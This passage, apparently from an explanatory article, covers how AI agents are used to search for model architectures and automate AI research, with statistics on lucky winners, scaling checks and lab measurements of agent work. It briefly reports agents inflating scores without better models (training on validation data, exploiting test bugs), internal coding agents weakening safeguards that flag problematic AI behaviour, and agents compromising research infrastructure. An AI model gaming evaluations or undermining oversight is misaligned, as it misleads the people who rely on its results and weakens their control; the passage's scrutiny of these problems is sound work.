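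The choice also depends on how many runs the team can do. The conventional tuners in that study each had time for more than 300 trials. If each run takes a day and the team can do only 20, a language model's prior knowledge is probably more useful than a tuner's statistics, since agents tend to make their largest gains early.

It also helps to decide in advance when to switch methods. AgentNAS ends a phase after 64 successful tests without an improvement, but a team with expensive runs would need a lower limit. Agents are unreliable at deciding when to switch. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, for example, noted that it was stuck but carried on.

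Before crediting an agent with a better architecture, a team can run the same agent without letting it change the architecture, and also run a random search with the same number of trials. Each control costs about $5 or less per 100 runs at the scale of Wijaya's study.

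## Filtering ideas and following them up at larger scale

A search usually ends with a list of changes that each beat the baseline once, in a short run of a small model. Few teams have enough compute to try them all at full scale, so they test the changes in stages, with fewer changes and more compute per change at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | A program or reviewer rejects proposals before any training | Broken code and repeats of old ideas |
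| Short proxy run | Each remaining candidate trains briefly on a small model | Wasting compute on weak ideas |
| Repeat | The leaders and the baseline train again with new random seeds | Lucky scores |
| Remove parts | The team takes out one part at a time and retrains | Crediting the wrong part |
| Combine | The surviving changes train together | Changes that cancel each other out |
| Promote | The winners train as larger models, for longer | Gains that exist only in small models |
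| Fit a scaling curve | The team extrapolates from several sizes | Gains that shrink with size |
| Confirm | The final model faces tests that nobody used in the search | Overfitting to the earlier tests |

Screening takes little compute but can throw out good ideas. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals would help, and the screen passes 80% of those and 30% of the rest. That leaves 16 good ideas among 310, so the share of good ideas rises from 2% to about 5%, but four good ones are lost. A team can estimate this loss by running a random sample of the rejected proposals.

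### Successive halving

A common rule for dividing compute among the remaining candidates is successive halving. It gives every candidate the same short run, drops the worse half, and repeats with longer runs until one is left. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013 for general selection problems, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applied it to tuning machine-learning models. Many versions drop two thirds of the candidates each time, which is the default in *Hyperband* (2016). *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) illustrates this version with 81 candidates. If the first runs take five minutes, the schedule is:

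| Round | Candidates | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 5 | 405 |
| 2 | 27 | 15 | 405 |
| 3 | 9 | 45 | 405 |
| 4 | 3 | 135 | 405 |
| 5 | 1 | 405 | 405 |

The whole schedule takes about 34 hours on one GPU. Training all 81 candidates for 405 minutes each would take almost 23 days.

The saving depends on short and long runs ranking the candidates in a similar order, as *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) points out. A candidate in 28th place after five minutes never gets a longer run, however good it would have become. Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, sometimes with many candidates and short first runs, sometimes with fewer candidates and longer first runs. Candidates can also be filtered by increasing the model or task size. The search that found Lion and the Genesys system both tested fewer candidates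 at each larger scale.

### How luck produces winners

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes and none of them has any effect, so the scores differ only by luck. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n scores beats the average by an expected

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. For n = 100 the result is about 2.5σ. If identical programs typically differ by 0.002 bits per byte, the best of 100 useless changes will look like a gain of 0.005. For 10,000 useless changes, the expected lead is about 3.9σ.

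Autoresearch keeps a change if it beats the best score so far, which produces a different count of false successes. After k useless changes, the loop has made k + 1 equally good runs, including the baseline. The chance that the latest run is the best of them is 1/(k + 1), so the expected number of useless changes it keeps in 100 trials is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{101} \approx 4.2$$

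In *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*, Sharon describes finding six "improvements" in 700 experiments and having no confidence in any of them. Luck alone would produce about 6.1 in that many trials, on average.

After a large real gain, more useless changes are kept, because the new record has not yet been inflated by repeated luck and is easier to beat by chance. One such gain halfway through 100 trials raises the expected number of useless changes kept from about four to seven. Luck can also hide real gains. After 100 trials of useless changes, the record is about 2.5σ better than the program's true average score, so a change that improves that average by σ has less than a 10% chance of beating the record in a single run.

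#### Repeating the winners

The way to catch this is to retrain the winner and the baseline with fresh seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. The team should leave out the score that made the winner stand out, since that score was probably lucky. With r new runs of each program, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}$$

If the team reruns each program five times, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is 0.63σ, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across runs of the same program. A useless change that led by 2.5σ in the first test will have no lead on average in the new runs, and the chance that it leads by 2.5σ again is less than 1 in 10,000. To detect a real gain as small as σ, the team needs about eight runs of each program, because the expected gain is then two standard errors.

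The new seeds used for repeat runs must change the starting weights. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) describes seven extra training runs to test whether gains of 0.3% to 2% on a small language model were noise. Changing the starting weights affected the result quite a lot, while other randomness during training had little effect. Repeats that all start from the same weights would therefore make a result look more certain than it is.

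To set a new record in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, a submission must beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and include enough independent runs to show this margin at p < 0.01, according to the rules in *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*. Changes that only make the same computation faster are exempt. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the organizers reproduced every record on the main leaderboard, and that coding agents made submissions harder to review and score.

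A fixed significance threshold becomes too lenient when agents produce many candidates. If a team tests 100 useless changes for any gain at p < 0.01, one will pass on average. Dividing the threshold by the number of candidates, to 0.0001 here, corrects for this but requires more runs. The correction matters for long searches such as Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, in which two agents made about 10,000 runs and cut the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. After that many attempts, a 2% gain is weak evidence of a real improvement unless fresh runs reproduce it.

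Measuring the noise also helps a person decide whether to stop. In a hobbyist's account on The New Guard, an autoresearch agent ran about 60 experiments with results within 0.005 bits per byte of its baseline before it tested how much results varied between seeds. Running that test first would have shown how large a difference to look for.

### Stopping weak runs early

Another way to save compute is to end a run as soon as it looks hopeless. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, describe a version of autoresearch that does this and also trains its agent by reinforcement learning. Every 30 seconds, the system fits a curve to the training loss so far:

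$$\hat{L}(t) = a\,t^{-b} + c$$

Here t is the time since the run began, and a, b and c are numbers the program adjusts to fit the data. The system extends the curve to the five-minute limit and stops the run if the predicted score is worse than the record by more than a set margin. Such a prediction can be wrong when the learning rate drops near the end of training, because the loss then often falls faster than the fitted curve.

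The reported savings are inconsistent. The system stopped 54% of its runs early, after an average of 38% of their allotted time. With these figures, the paper's formula gives a 1.5-fold increase in the number of runs, but the stated increase is 1.35-fold. The results table lists 101 runs in eight hours, compared with the 96 five-minute runs that would have fit without early stopping.

Jain and colleagues also claim that the loop "provably converges to the minimum achievable" score, but their proof shows only that the best score found so far converges to some value, not that this value is the minimum. It must converge because the loop replaces it only with a lower score, and it cannot fall below zero. But suppose the minimum achievable score is 0.80 and the best score found falls from 1.00 to 0.95, then to 0.925, with each gain half as large as the one before. The score would keep improving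 forever without getting below 0.90.

The claim would hold if every trial were an independent draw from a fixed distribution that included scores close to the minimum. But random search would then have the same guarantee, and an agent that learns from earlier results does not make independent draws. The guarantee also covers only the recorded score. Because the loop accepts programs based on single runs, a worse program can replace a good one through a lucky score, so running the loop forever is not safe in the way the paper suggests.

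The experimental results are doubtful too. After 101 runs, the reported score was 2.681 bits per byte, compared with 2.791 for random search and 2.847 for the starting program. Other teams report about 1.0 for Karpathy's unmodified program, so even the best of these scores is more than twice as high as expected. Jain and colleagues also say they fine-tuned the attention weights of Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic does not release that model's weights.

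### Removing and combining changes

A candidate that survives the repeats may still contain parts that do nothing. Removing one part at a time usually finds them, but it can mislead when two parts do the same job. Suppose a model with changes A and B gains 0.010 bits per byte, and a model with either one alone gains 0.009. Removing A costs only 0.001, and so does removing B, so a team that looked only at removals might discard both and lose the entire gain. Adding each change to the baseline separately reveals the overlap, which the team can measure as an interaction:

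$$I = g_{AB} - g_A - g_B = 0.010 - 0.009 - 0.009 = -0.008$$

Here g is the gain from each version. A negative value means the changes overlap or interfere, and a positive value means they help each other.

Testing every combination of 20 changes would take 2²⁰ runs, or about a million. Adopting all 20 and then removing each one in turn takes 21 runs, before any repeats. The gains from Karpathy's two-day run added up, according to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*.

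Four minor architectural choices, each used in at least one of the Olmo, Llama and Qwen model families, have little effect on their own, but combining three or more of them can lower a model's performance on long texts by up to 47%. This drop doesn't show up in the loss on short texts, so a team has to test the combination on long texts directly.

### Why rankings change with scale

Candidates can change rank when models get larger or train for longer. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) summarizes experiments on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the standard amount of text for their size. Optimizers that treat a layer's update as a matrix, as Muon does, lost part of their lead as the models grew. Muon led some comparisons with short training, but SOAP, a related optimizer, or similar methods led when training was longer. Sometimes the optimizer that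 was ahead partway through training was behind by the end.

The survey therefore recommends testing a grid of model sizes and amounts of text per parameter. Even a small grid, with three sizes, three amounts of text and three seeds, requires 54 runs to compare one candidate with the baseline, so a team can do this only for the few most promising candidates.

Settings in the small runs can also distort how candidates rank. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 trained models to test whether small models could pick the best training data for large ones. At standard learning rates, the small and large models' rankings had a correlation below 0.75, and a poor choice could raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25. At much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. Some data mixtures had probably ranked first in the small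 runs because they happened to suit the standard learning rate. The same could happen with architectures, although the study did not test them.

Small models can be very good predictors of how larger ones will perform. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites one case in which researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute, and another in which small models stopped being useful for choosing data once other training settings changed. Small runs alone cannot show which case applies, so the team has to check some predictions with larger runs.

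Hardware can also change the ranking of models, since a large model that loses a five-minute test on a slow GPU may win it on a fast one.

#### Fitting a scaling curve

Results at several sizes allow a team to estimate what will happen at the next. A common formula is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, C is the compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are fitted numbers. A larger α means that the part of the loss above E falls faster as compute grows. The team fits one curve to the candidate and another to the baseline, then looks at the gap. For example, if the candidate's lead is 0.03 at 100 million parameters, 0.02 at 300 million and 0.01 at 1 billion, it will probably be gone by 3 billion.

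### AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design

Researchers at Meta took designs from agents through several of these stages. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRA-Compose, a system that arranges existing kinds of layers, and AIRA-Design, which writes new code. An AI-generated podcast about the paper, *An AI Agent Swapped In Focal Loss* (2026), gives some further details but is less reliable.

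#### From million-parameter models to 3 billion

According to the podcast, an AIRA-Compose agent fills each of 16 positions with attention, a feed-forward layer or a Mamba block, which gives 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible layouts. A simpler version without Mamba has 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Eleven agents with a 24-hour budget tried about 2,300 different layouts, using models with a few million parameters. Almost none of their submissions failed, because the agents only had to write a list of layers.

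The team then grouped the best layouts to find shared patterns, and extrapolated those patterns to models with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, much as Composer does. This produced 14 architectures. The AIRAformers are transformers, and the AIRAhybrids also contain Mamba blocks.

| Architecture | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AIRAformer-D, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2 | 2.4% higher accuracy on downstream tasks |
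| AIRAhybrid-D, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2 | 3.8% higher accuracy on downstream tasks |
| AIRAformer-C | Llama 3.2 | Scales 54% faster |
| AIRAformer-C | Composer's best transformer | Scales 71% faster |
| AIRAhybrid-C | Nemotron-2 | Scales 23% faster |
| AIRAhybrid-C | Composer's best hybrid | Scales 37% faster |

"Scales 54% faster" refers to the slope of the scaling curve. If Llama 3.2's loss fell by 0.10 for each tenfold increase in compute, a 54% steeper slope would mean a fall of 0.154. The figure does not mean the model is 54% better at any particular size.

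The evidence for these slopes is thin. The podcast gives three model sizes and five compute budgets. The usual method fits a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the best model size. A parabola passes exactly through any three points, so three sizes are too few to estimate the fit's error. The largest models had 3 billion parameters, and the slopes may not hold beyond that.

The accuracy results are stronger, since the team trained the 1-billion-parameter models directly. AIRAhybrid-D had a validation loss of about 2.72 after 37.5 billion tokens, compared with 2.82 for Llama 3.2. A gap that large is probably not luck, even though the podcast reports only one run per model in this comparison. But single runs are not enough to establish which hybrid is best. The team also found that designs with more attention won when every model trained on the same amount of text, while more balanced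 designs won when every model used the same compute.

People designed most of the process around the agents. Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* notes that they defined the kinds of layers, the space of designs and the evaluation. They also wrote the rules for grouping and enlarging the winners. The agents proposed layouts, ran the small tests and used the scores to choose what to try next. Meta had not released the code or weights when the paper came out, so outsiders could not rerun the promotion stages.

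#### Writing attention and training code

AIRA-Design used 20 agents. On the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with long inputs, the networks they designed came within 2.3% of the best human result for matching documents and within 2.6% for classifying text. The podcast quotes the researchers as saying these designs largely recombined known kinds of attention.

The agents also worked on Karpathy's autoresearch program. Claude Opus 4.5, always building on its best version so far, reached 0.968 bits per byte, below the previous published minimum of about 0.98. An agent probably set that earlier record too, since Karpathy's session logs already showed one reaching 0.9773, though the podcast attributes the record to people.

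The unmodified program scored about 1.01 in Meta's tests, 0.998 in Karpathy's session and 0.991 in the study by Ferreira and colleagues. Differences in hardware or setup can therefore move the score by about 0.02, twice the margin of the new record, so each team needs to run its own baseline.

According to the podcast, the largest single gain, about 0.036, came when the agent replaced the usual loss with focal loss, an idea from object detection:

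$$\text{usual loss} = -\ln p \qquad\qquad \text{focal loss} = -(1-p)^{\gamma} \ln p$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, and γ is a positive hyperparameter. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, so training concentrates on the hard ones. The agent rewrote the whole program at each step, so other edits may have contributed to the gain.

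When an idea changes the loss function, its score needs to be recomputed with the original loss to show whether the model itself improved. If the scoring code takes its loss from the edited program, switching from cross-entropy to focal loss will improve the score even though every prediction stays the same. For example, when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, cross-entropy is 0.69, but focal loss with γ = 1 is 0.35.

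### Higher scores without better models

An agent can raise its score, intentionally or not, in many ways that do not improve the model. Its program may train on the validation data, give the network access to the answers, exploit a bug in the test, or tune the random seed.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, measured how much unreliable scoring can hurt a search. Their system, also from Meta, enters past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. In one version, the agents divided the data themselves and reported their own scores. In the other, the system divided the labeled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final program. It hid the labels of the last two parts from the agents and scored every program in a separate environment.

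| Scoring | Average percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The agents kept improving over two more days of searching with hidden scoring, but not with self-reported scores. The paper's table implies gains of 15.0 and 19.7 points from hidden scoring, though its text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

Earlier researchers had blamed such stagnation on overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by choosing the final program with the same data that had guided the search. If the search had overfitted to that data, the choice should have been worse than one made with unused data, but the results were almost the same. They concluded that the main cause was inconsistent scoring, including bugs that gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data. They add that real overfitting may still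 appear in longer searches.

Some safeguards are simple to automate. Hugging Face runs an agent loop that stops if anyone changes the protected code or if three training runs fail in a row. It also logs every completed run, so a person can later count how many attempts it took to find the winner.

As a final check, the team retrains the winning candidate from a clean copy of the code and scores it on the unused test set, with a program the agent could not edit. If the candidate fails and the team uses that result to pick another, the test set has become validation data, and the next candidate needs a new test set.

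## The research work that people still do

Autoresearch and similar systems each run one experiment loop. An AI company also has to choose which problems to run experiments on, keep large clusters of chips working and decide what to do with the results. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of how much of this wider work they hand to agents. Agents now write most of Anthropic's code and finish many tasks that would take a person hours, but people still choose the problems and decide which results to build on.

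### Six phases of AI research

Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entries for computer researchers are too vague to show which parts of AI research a machine can do. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, offers a finer list of more than 60 tasks in six phases in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

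| Phase | What it covers | Example from an architecture search |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing to look for a faster attention layer |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Proposing a layer that mixes attention with convolution |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the layer and a test for it |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching the runs and restarting the ones that crash |
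| Analyze | Experiments, models, outside work | Working out why one layout scored higher |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Telling the team which layout to train at full size |

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (it adds nothing) to 5 (it does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large pieces of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a broad request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI describes these ratings, which are its own estimates, as quite subjective. The list is also based on how people work today, so it may include tasks that AI systems don't need, such as writing memos for colleagues, and omit other ways they might make progress.

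### Building and running

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

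Anthropic repeats one test for every new model, which gives a better comparison over time. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

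The result shows a large improvement in one kind of work, an experiment loop much like autoresearch. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so the result does not mean that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times as fast.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's measurements cover many kinds of real work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

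In November, OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which counts successes without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimated time for a person | Success without help, March | Success without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

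The rates also differ widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. One likely reason is that many failures in a training run look alike, such as a sudden jump in the loss, while new inference code has to be correct and fast inside a large existing system. A company could therefore automate most of one job in the "run" phase and still need people for much of the "build" phase.

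Researchers now spend part of their day supervising several agents at once. In October, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents running together. These numbers measure activity, regardless of whether the agents were working on good ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents. The median for compute was 30%, which suggests that respondents found compute harder to give up than staff.

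### What counts as a success

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify sessions because it could not ask a person to grade every one. The company sorted tasks by how long each would probably take a person and counted only those whose outcomes it could determine. It also left out any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The reported rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The uncertain cases are probably not a random sample, because it is much harder to confirm that an agent chose a sensible experiment than that a crashed program runs again.

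The trend also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. The overall success rate is an average over different kinds of task:

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_k (\text{share of tasks of kind } k) \times (\text{success rate on kind } k)$$

If researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, in equal numbers, and agents succeeded at 79% and 25% of these tasks respectively, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 80% of the delegated tasks, the overall rate would rise to 68%, even if the agents had not improved at either job. A change in the mix of tasks can also hide real progress. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the average.

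Sorting tasks by length removes part of this problem, but two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in how well they suit an agent. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI cautioned that the rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect changes in what researchers assigned. The November comparison also used an updated method, so its numbers do not continue the September series. A fixed test, like Anthropic's training-speed task, isn't affected by changes in what researchers delegate, but it covers much less of the job.

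In Anthropic's own measure of everyday work, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted a success only when the agent had clearly succeeded without needing correction. Anthropic and OpenAI group tasks differently and use different judges, so this figure does not show that Anthropic's agents are twice as good as OpenAI's.

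### Analyzing and communicating

Agents have taken over much of the work of diagnosing failures. OpenAI says that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also fell. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

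In both cases it is obvious when the problem is solved. Deciding whether a research result is right takes more judgment, and agents have given people more material to check. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop" in interviews. It also points to the company's AI-written mathematics papers. A day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

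Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Claude now reviews every proposed change first. After having Claude review old code, the company estimated that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful, since the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but Claude would still have missed the other two thirds.

A person usually still gives final approval, even when an agent has done the rest of the work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Safety is one reason to keep this step. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

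### Deciding

OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by Epoch AI's phases. In January 2026, most of it went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

This measure counts tokens, and a decision takes far fewer tokens than the code that follows from it. A single sentence can commit a team to a month of training. Agents could therefore have a large influence on plans despite a small share of tokens. OpenAI's description suggests that they do not. The company says people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and make the final decision on whether to enlarge, halt or release a system.

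One such decision came in July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, computing power for models of that class fell by another 59.2%, and researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models.

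Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads also gives little weight to decisions. The company published the index in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means nearly the same as level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. None of the work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

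The index weights each task by the human working time it takes and relies partly on ratings by Claude. If a researcher spent 2 hours choosing an experiment and 38 hours building and running it, and Claude led everything except the choice, the index would be 95%, although a person had still decided what to study. Before agents were good enough to help much, researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* had already said that forming a hypothesis was fast and implementing it was slow, but that both were crucial.

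### Testing research judgment

Anthropic has tried to measure judgment directly, by asking whether Claude would have chosen a better next step than a researcher did. The test uses real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It has four steps:

1. Find a moment when the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course for a while.
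2. Show a Claude model only the work from before the detour.
3. Ask it what it would do next.
4. Have a separate Claude, which can see how the session turned out, judge whether the person or the model had the better idea.

There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat the researcher in 64%, or about 17 more moments. Each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

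The 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so a model could often win by suggesting almost any sensible alternative. The judge also had access to the outcome of the researcher's direction, which had led nowhere, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The judge is therefore unlikely to be simply biased toward Claude, and the result depends heavily on which moments are tested.

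The two rates allow a rough calculation. If a share s of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model would have the better idea in a share

$$0.64\,s + 0.20\,(1-s)$$

of all decisions. This exceeds one half only when s is above about 0.68. Claude's next steps would therefore be better overall only for a researcher who went off course more than two thirds of the time. Ordinary decisions, which are neither detours nor especially strong, could change this estimate, and Anthropic did not test them separately.

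A second piece of evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' project on supervising a strong model with a weaker one. The score was the share of a gap that a method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If these scores were 60% and 80%, closing 23% of the gap would give a score of 64.6%, and closing 97% would give 79.4%. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute.

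The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed, built, ran and analyzed every experiment. They had roughly ten times as many working hours as two people have in a normal week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which gave the agents a number to improve. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a weakness shared by many winners of small architecture searches. The project shows that agents can explore a well-posed question better than people with less time, but a company would still need someone to notice that the method stops working at full scale.

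### How much depends on choosing the direction

Anthropic raises an objection to its own evidence, which is that the work people still do may matter most. An assistant that can run any experiment does not drive progress if it cannot identify which experiments are worth running. Interviews at OpenAI give this view some support. According to The Rundown AI, researchers criticized the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it detected that it was stuck but carried on.

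Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through great insights, since ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are already good at most of that. The history of architecture search fits both sides of this argument. Karpathy's agent cut training time by 11% with about 20 small changes, and a company that kept finding such improvements would make steady progress. But the searches from NASNet to AIRA-Design mostly refined or recombined known parts, and none produced an idea as influential as the transformer.

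Even if people keep choosing the direction, research can speed up, but the work that remains with them limits how much. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The overall speedup depends on the share of the work that AI speeds up and how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes 60% of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole gets done only about 1.8 times as fast. If people keep 5% of the work and everything else becomes instant, the overall speedup is limited to 20 times.

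This may help explain why Anthropic's estimates look inconsistent. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company still did not believe its research as a whole was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

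In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an outside estimate after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff over about 11 weeks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. Because the estimate compares Anthropic with its own past rather than with the same company without AI, it does not isolate the effect of the agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check METR's main inference, that AI caused the faster progress.

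The more ambitious reading is that judgment is a skill that models are acquiring. Anthropic compares it to explaining jokes, which earlier models did badly and later ones learned to do. The rise from 51% to 64% and a change between two OpenAI models also support this reading. OpenAI researchers said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

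Anthropic's test is better evidence of how well models choose the next step within a project than of how well they choose projects. All 129 test moments came from investigations that a researcher had already decided to start. A model could become very good at choosing the next step and still be poor at deciding which investigations deserve a month of a company's computing power. A fair test of that decision would have to compare whole projects chosen by people with whole projects chosen by models, and each comparison could take months.

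## Judging whether a model can design its successor

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion." *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) links this idea to current interest in recursive self-improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber later proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after finding a mathematical proof that the change would help. Such proofs are almost impossible in real engineering, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷's *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), a Chinese blog post on self-improving AI. Today's systems instead make a change, test it and keep it if the score improves, so a claim that a model has designed its successor is only as strong as the tests behind it.

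### Five conditions

A successor has to be more capable than the model that helped to build it, and it has to be able to take over that model's research work. To show that a model designed one, a team needs evidence of five things:

| Condition | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The model chooses the change | Records of the model picking the problem, the design and the tests without a person steering it |
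| The change applies to a model of its own class | Tests on a model about as large and capable as the designer |
| The gain survives full-scale training | A complete training run that beats the old design at the same cost |
| The gain holds across broad tests | Better results on tasks that the search never used, with no serious loss of speed, reliability or safety |
| The new model is better at the same research | The old and new models each improve the same starting model with the same budget, and the new one does it better |

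A model that meets every condition except the last would still be very valuable, because it would have designed a better model. But the process is recursive only if the new model is also better at designing models.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call the check for this a swap test. In simplified form, it measures

$$G = q(\text{new}, S, C) - q(\text{old}, S, C)$$

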